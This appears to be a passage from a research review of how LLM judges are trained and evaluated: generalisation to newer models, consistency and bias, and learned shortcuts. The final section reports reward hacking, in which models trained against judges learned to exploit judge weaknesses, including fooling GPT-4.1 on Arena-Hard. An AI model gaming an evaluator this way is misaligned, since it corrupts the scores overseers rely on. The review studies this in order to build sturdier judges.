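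Each comparison item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models. The older and newer test sets used the same questions. Singh and colleagues trained three starting models with SFT, DPO and an equally weighted combined loss, using 70,000 examples from either the older or the newer group. They never trained a judge on answers from its own starting model.

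The table shows results on questions the judges had not seen in training. An answer pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Starting model | Training | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
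| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Combined | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Combined | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
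| Mistral-24B | Combined | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every trained judge beat its starting model on both older and newer answers, by 5 to 33 points. Without judge training, Llama scored 30.8% on older answers and 27.8% on newer ones, Ministral scored 33.8% and 29.1%, and Mistral scored 40.8% and 38.0%. The prompt specifies a final output that contains only a verdict, so the starting models may have answered without reasoning, which would make the gains look larger.

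Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, but so did the starting models. The average fall was 3.6 points for the judges and 3.5 for the starting models, so the judges kept most of their advantage. Newer answers therefore seem harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. Singh and colleagues instead conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that generalise to stronger models.

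### Whether to retrain on newer answers

Training on newer answers still raised accuracy on the newer test set for every starting model and training method, by an average of 1.1 points with SFT, 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with the combined loss. Each test set has about 2,500 answer pairs, so a one-point gain could be due to chance, but the larger gains are unlikely to be.

In Singh and colleagues' raw scores, the largest gain was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B trained with the combined loss. In the text of their paper, they attribute that gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and write that larger judges benefit more from retraining. With DPO, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral-8B and less than Llama-3.1-8B, so these results don't support a trend with size.

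On older models' answers, the retrained judges scored an average of 1.1 points lower than judges trained on those answers, with differences ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. A team could therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one without losing much accuracy on older models' answers.

Singh and colleagues also tried an update that needs less compute than full retraining, giving the DPO judges trained on older answers one more pass of DPO on newer ones. On unseen questions, the update changed raw accuracy on newer answers by +3.3 points for Llama, 0.0 for Ministral and +0.7 for Mistral, and left all three about four points below the judges trained on newer answers from the start. These scores don't support the paper's claim that the update nearly matched full retraining for Ministral and Mistral.

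### Unseen questions

The tests above used new questions, but Singh and colleagues also tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set. The judges did better on the training questions than on the new ones in 17 of 18 cases. The advantage averaged 2.5 points after SFT, 5.8 after DPO and 6.3 after training with the combined loss. The largest advantage was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B with the combined loss.

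The untrained models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by only 0.3 points on average, so this fall, unlike the one on newer answers, must come from training. A likely reason is that each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so a judge that has seen the problem many times can remember the answer instead of checking the reasoning. A test that reuses training questions would then overstate how well the judge works on new ones, and CPA's correctness scores may be too high for this reason.

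### Whether the recipe changed the outcome

The training method had a large effect on accuracy. Judges trained on newer answers and tested on newer answers to unseen questions averaged 44.6% across the three starting models with SFT, 56.6% with DPO and 63.8% with the combined loss. Singh and colleagues tried several learning rates for SFT and used standard settings for the other two, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain SFT's low scores.

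How well DPO alone worked depended heavily on the starting model. It beat SFT by 15 points for Ministral and 22 for Mistral, but was slightly worse than SFT for Llama. Adding the SFT loss to DPO raised the Llama judge from 40.9% to 59.3% and the other two by less than two points. The combined loss was the safest choice in this experiment. The study included no judge trained with SFT and then DPO, so it can't show whether two separate stages would have helped Llama as much.

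Accuracy fell on newer answers with every training method. SFT judges lost the least accuracy on unseen questions, but they had also gained the least from training, and they remained less accurate than the combined-loss judges on both familiar and unseen questions.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, and report the same trends with smaller changes. For Ministral and Mistral, judges trained on older answers lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on newer ones, while the untrained models lost 1.3 and 1.4. Retraining on newer answers added between 1.3 and 4.4 points. The questions in both datasets have objectively correct answers, so judges of style or helpfulness could respond differently to newer answers.

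### Old judges against newer untrained models

The two groups in that study are about one model generation apart. *FairJudge* covers a longer period, testing two judges from 2023, JudgeLM-7B and PandaLM-7B, alongside models that had no judge training. The scores are percentage agreement with the reference verdicts.

| Model | Judge training | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
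| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | No | 40.80 | 37.13 | 42.07 |
| JudgeLM-7B (2023) | Yes | 78.00 | 66.77 | 46.57 |
| PandaLM-7B (2023) | Yes | 67.42 | 65.82 | 53.00 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | No | 72.15 | 70.05 | 77.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | No | 73.84 | 69.63 | 82.08 |
| FairJudge-8B (2026) | Yes | 78.82 | 76.83 | 84.79 |

On RewardBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B beat JudgeLM by 31 points and PandaLM by 24. JudgeLM scored 46.57%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is possible because the judges could also call a tie, which is never the correct answer on RewardBench.

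JudgeLM holds up much better on its own test, where it still beats the newer Qwen3-8B by about six points. Its training seems to have taught it to evaluate answers like those in its dataset, and RewardBench contains harder and more varied items, including code. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model built on Vicuna, is a rough stand-in for a model of the same age that wasn't trained as a judge. It is far behind JudgeLM on the JudgeLM test but only 4.5 points behind on RewardBench. Switching to a newer model raised the RewardBench score much more than training the old one as a judge did.

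Scores for untrained models also depend on how a team runs them. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, agreed with the PandaLM labels on 64.8% of items in *FairJudge*, but on 76.0% in the study by Huang and colleagues. This 11-point difference may come from the prompt or from different releases of the model. It is larger than FairJudge-8B's 7.2-point gain on the same test, so a team could report a large gain from training simply because it prompted the starting model badly. The two papers' scores for the trained judges JudgeLM and PandaLM differ less, by 1.0 to 4.4 points on the PandaLM and JudgeLM tests, probably because a trained judge has a fixed prompt.

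### Trained judges against current frontier models

The clearest win for a trained judge over frontier models is the CPA judge from Zangooei and colleagues, which beat Gemini 3.6 Flash by an average of 11.8 points. One of the six criteria, whether an answer reads as AI-written, has a large effect on that figure. The three frontier models scored between 30.1 and 53.9 on it, below the untrained Qwen3-8B's 64.0. Without that criterion, the best frontier model is GPT 5.6, which averages 84.1, and the trained judge leads it by 9.5 points. Labelled examples in the frontier models' prompts might have reduced the gap further.

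The evidence from a more general test is much weaker. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports results on 297 items from RewardBench 2, after training on about 1,500 other items from the same benchmark. Together AI sells fine-tuning and access to open models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 57.9% | 62.6% |
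| Qwen3 235B | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 61.6% | – |

After training, gpt-oss judged 14 more items correctly and Qwen3 judged four fewer. The trained gpt-oss and the untrained Qwen3 each beat GPT-5.2 by only three items, less than the standard error of each score (about 2.8 points, or eight items).

Together AI ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. Ties counted against a model, and GPT-5.2 had 71. When it picked a winner, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for both open models before training.

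Each training pair also consisted of two answers to a user's question, not two judgments, so any improvement in judging would be indirect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the judge training described in earlier sections.

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (November 2026) found that the best general models agreed more closely with reference verdicts on customer-service conversations than specialised "decision models" did. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest overall agreement, at 0.60, followed by GPT-5.6-Luna at 0.59 and GPT-6-Luna at 0.58. The best decision model, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, reached 0.52. This evidence is indirect because the decision models may not have been trained on judgments. The reference verdicts came from two other models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude-Sonnet-5.5, so the scores don't measure agreement with people.

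Specialised models did especially badly at small sizes. Agreement with GPT-6.1-Sol fell from 0.45 to 0.18 for the decision model Clef when it had 9 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, and from 0.43 to 0.14 for OpenJev, another decision model. Performance on a related task also did not reliably predict performance as a judge. Gemini-Decision-1 was the best decision model at classification but reached only 0.42 as a judge.

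## Consistency, bias and shortcuts in trained judges

A judge with good accuracy can still be unreliable on many items. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better on 60% of comparison items and picks whichever answer comes first on the rest. If the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right on 80% of items, a respectable score in most of the tables above. But it changes its verdict on 40% of items when the two answers swap places.

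A judge can also contradict itself across item types. In the Moon example, it might rate answer B a 4 and answer A a 3, then pick A when comparing them side by side. Or it might be consistent for a bad reason, such as always preferring the longer answer. Training can reduce the first two problems, but it can also teach the judge a new shortcut.

### How Sage measures consistency

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a benchmark that needs no human labels because it tests whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and can call a tie.

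The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. If ties are rare, it is 100% minus position consistency. The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both answer orders, no ranking fits. Reversing one preference fixes this and changes two verdicts, one for each order.

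The two measures overlap heavily, so the second adds little here. No ranking can fit a pair whose verdict depends on the order, so each such pair adds at least one to the second measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its verdict on 81.5% of the harder pairs, or 12.2 of 15, and scored 12.4 on the second measure. For all ten models in the table below, the second measure exceeds the number of such pairs by at most one on the harder set.

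### Trained judges are usually more consistent

Sage has an easy set and a hard set of answers to the same questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question, so they are closer in quality. The table gives each figure before and after judge training.

| Judge | Starting model | Verdicts that changed, easy set (%) | Verdicts that changed, hard set (%) | Order violations, hard set |
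|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.0 → 24.5 | 68.7 → 49.0 | 11.2 → 7.7 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.9 → 21.3 | 81.5 → 52.8 | 12.4 → 8.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.9 → 36.8 | 76.5 → 59.2 | 11.6 → 9.5 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1 → 12.5 | 57.3 → 44.0 | 8.9 → 6.6 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.9 → 36.9 | 81.5 → 64.3 | 12.4 → 10.3 |
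| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.0 → 51.5 | 68.7 → 75.7 | 11.2 → 11.5 |

All six judges were more consistent than their starting models on the easy set, and five were more consistent on the hard set. Most of these changes are far too large to be sampling noise. When Feng and colleagues ran an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ten times, its instability score had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points.

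The trained judges were still not very consistent. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on 50% of pairs, and four of the six trained judges changed theirs more often than that on the hard set. The same untrained Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 38.8% of pairs, less often than any of the trained judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 25.0%. As with accuracy, choosing a newer starting model can matter more than training an old one.

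JudgeLRM-3B got worse on the hard set. It declined on factual questions, precise instructions and staying on topic, but improved slightly in mathematics and safety. Feng and colleagues suspect that it learned biases from its training data, and that the 7-billion-parameter version could reason well enough to resist them. The output format may also have contributed, since JudgeLRM learned to score both answers, while Sage's main prompt requires a letter.

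These results provide little evidence about DPO. Feng and colleagues name a training method only for the JudgeLRM judges, which used GRPO, and Prometheus 2 is the merged SFT judge described earlier. The stage-by-stage results for DeCert's Qwen judge are better evidence, since nearly all of its improvement in judging correctly in both answer orders came from DPO.

Some of the inconsistency can be reduced without training. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This lowered instability by a relative 16.1%, which suggests that the judge had been changing its criteria from pair to pair.

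### What a consistency score can't detect

A judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both of Sage's measures. A judge that always picked the longer answer would too, because length gives a clear ranking that doesn't depend on the order in which the answers are shown.

Inconsistent judges tend to be inaccurate. Across 13 general models, the rank correlation between instability on Sage and error rate on RewardBench 2 was 0.89. Feng and colleagues did not report this correlation for the trained judges. It could be weaker for them, since a judge trained on a biased dataset can learn a stable preference for the wrong thing.

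### Ratings that contradict comparisons

A team that uses one judge for both ratings and comparisons needs the two to agree. Feng and colleagues tested this by having general models rate each answer twice, then checking whether the answer with the higher average also won the comparison. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent model on the easy set, where its ratings and comparisons agreed on 77.7% of pairs, but on the hard set they agreed on only 41.5%. That is less than guessing would give if every pair had a winner, probably because close answers often receive the same rating, which can't match a comparison that has a winner.

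*FairJudge* reports a similar measure for a trained judge. On its own benchmark of about 1,000 items, FairJudge-8B's ratings and comparisons agreed in 65.52% of cases, compared with 60.59% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points at that sample size, so the improvement is probably real, but the trained judge's ratings and comparisons still disagreed in about a third of cases.

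Qwen3-VL-8B was already the most consistent of the untrained models in the comparison. Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times as large, reached 53.76%. FlexVL-7B, another trained judge, scored lowest at 46.00%, so judge training doesn't automatically produce this kind of consistency.

The consistency results cover only the finished judge, after SFT, DPO and GRPO, so they don't show what DPO contributed. The gain in consistency could also be a by-product of better accuracy, because two correct verdicts can't contradict each other. On the same benchmark, FairJudge's agreement with the reference verdicts rose by 5.2 points, about as much as its consistency. The benchmark came from the same process as the training data, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

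### Stable scores that people disagree with

A judge can also be consistent by giving the same item the same score each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared this kind of consistency with human agreement. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then rated each answer three times with the same rubric. Both are general instruction-tuned models with no judge training, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a training recipe.

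| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points out of 100 | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama-3-8B was more stable but less accurate than the other judge. Noise in the human ratings can't explain why the judges correlated poorly with people, because the annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right.

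The averages combine subjects with very different results. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.678 on factual questions but only about 0.13 on reasoning and writing. Each subject had only 60 answers, all from one very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply to judges of modern systems.

Repeating a prompt is also an easy test to pass, because almost any judge will give the same score every time at a sampling temperature of zero. Llama-3-8B was very stable in Tiwari's study, but Feng and colleagues found that it changed its verdict on 76.2% of 1,120 answer pairs when the answers swapped places. The two studies used different items and prompts, but a team that tested only repetition could easily miss a problem of that size.

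### A shortcut learned from the training labels

The clearest case of training adding a weakness is in failure attribution, where a judge reads the record of an agent's work and names the step where the agent went wrong. In one record, an agent looking for a book notes at step 7 that the book is not in a drawer, then assumes at step 8 that it has found the book. To recognise step 8 as the mistake, a judge should compare it with the earlier steps.

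In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 such records from an agent that plays text games. Each record has 30 steps and one error, which the benchmark's developers created by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at a chosen step. The steps after the error contain no written reasoning. In 310 of the 311 records, the last step with any reasoning is therefore the faulty one, so a rule that always picks this step is 99.7% accurate, even though it ignores the content of the steps.

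Xu and Gao used SFT, without DPO, to train two Qwen models to give the number of the faulty step with no rationale. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and tested it on tasks it had not seen. They then used DeepSeek V4 Pro to fill in the missing reasoning after the error, adding a sentence to each later step that explained the agent's action. The error and the agent's actions stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of records in which the judge named the right step.

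| Judge | Original records | With reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT, two runs | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after SFT, two runs | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |

The trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter model lost 4.5. The trained judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stops. When the added text removed that cue, every answer that became wrong moved to a step after the error.

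The judges had not simply learned to pick the last step with reasoning, since that would have moved their answers to step 30, and at most 8.4% moved there in any run. Another experiment helps to show that the position of the added text mattered, not its mere presence. Xu and Gao added the same uninformative sentence to each step after the error, which lowered the trained judges' scores by between 1.3 and 59.2 points. Adding it to the steps before the error did not lower the scores of the two trained judges they tested this way.

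Qwen3-8B was still more accurate after training than before, even on the altered records. It may not have learned to check one step against another, however, because the inserted errors also have recognisable wording. A simple word-based classifier that scores each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 original records and in 91.0% of the altered ones. The trained judge could have used the same wording, although rewording the faulty step did not reduce its accuracy.

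Testing on unseen questions exposes a judge that has memorised answers, but it did not help here because the same cue ran through the whole dataset. A team can look for such cues before training the judge by training a simple classifier on only part of each item. If the classifier can predict the correct verdict from a part that shouldn't be enough, the judge can probably learn to do so too. After training the judge, the team can alter the cue in some test items and see whether the judge's accuracy falls.

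The experiment covers one agent and one way of creating errors, so it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are. But there is little reason to expect DPO to prevent them. If the preferred judgment in each pair names the step where the reasoning stops and the rejected one names another step, the same cue distinguishes the two judgments.

Rationales might make a judge less dependent on a shortcut, as they partly did for Con-J when its training data favoured longer answers.

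### Training other models against a judge

Judging is harder when the judge's scores are used to train another model, because training rewards whatever scores highly, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* studied this using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. The reference judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to match its scores.

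The judges without reasoning were trained with SFT on the scores alone. The main reasoning judges were trained with SFT on the reference judge's reasoning and scores, and then with GRPO. The team then used each judge to train three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

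| Judge | Training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's final scores for models trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | SFT on scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | SFT on scores | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.1 | Low |
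| 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |

Agreement on a fixed test did not predict the results of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics written by the reference judge for each question had the highest agreement in the table. Models trained against it still learned to earn high scores from it while doing badly with the reference judge, which is known as reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had lower agreement, but models trained against it scored well with both it and the reference judge.

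Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Judges trained on shorter versions of the reference judge's reasoning agreed less with that judge, and the models trained against them did worse on average.

The reference judge's high scores were misleading too. The Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of writing better answers. The team found the same strategy in more than 100 outputs that they inspected. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

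A possible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so an output that fooled one also fooled the other. This would fit the results for the judges trained with GRPO alone, which learned the scores without seeing that reasoning. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and was not the teacher.

Judges that compare answers showed the same pattern. The trained judge without reasoning, at 8 billion parameters, matched the reference verdict on 90.0% of comparisons, and the reasoning judge of the same size matched it on 94.8%. The model trained against the judge without reasoning showed severe reward hacking. The model trained against the reasoning judge scored highly with the reference judge, again by exploiting the judges.

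None of these judges had a DPO stage, so the study doesn't show whether learning from bad judgments would make a judge harder to exploit. A team could test this by collecting outputs that had fooled the judge and building new DPO pairs from them. In each pair, the rejected response would be the judge's mistaken judgment, and the preferred response would be a judgment that identifies the problem. FairJudge already builds DPO pairs this way for simpler biases. The team would probably have to repeat the process, because a model trained against the improved judge could learn to exploit a new weakness.
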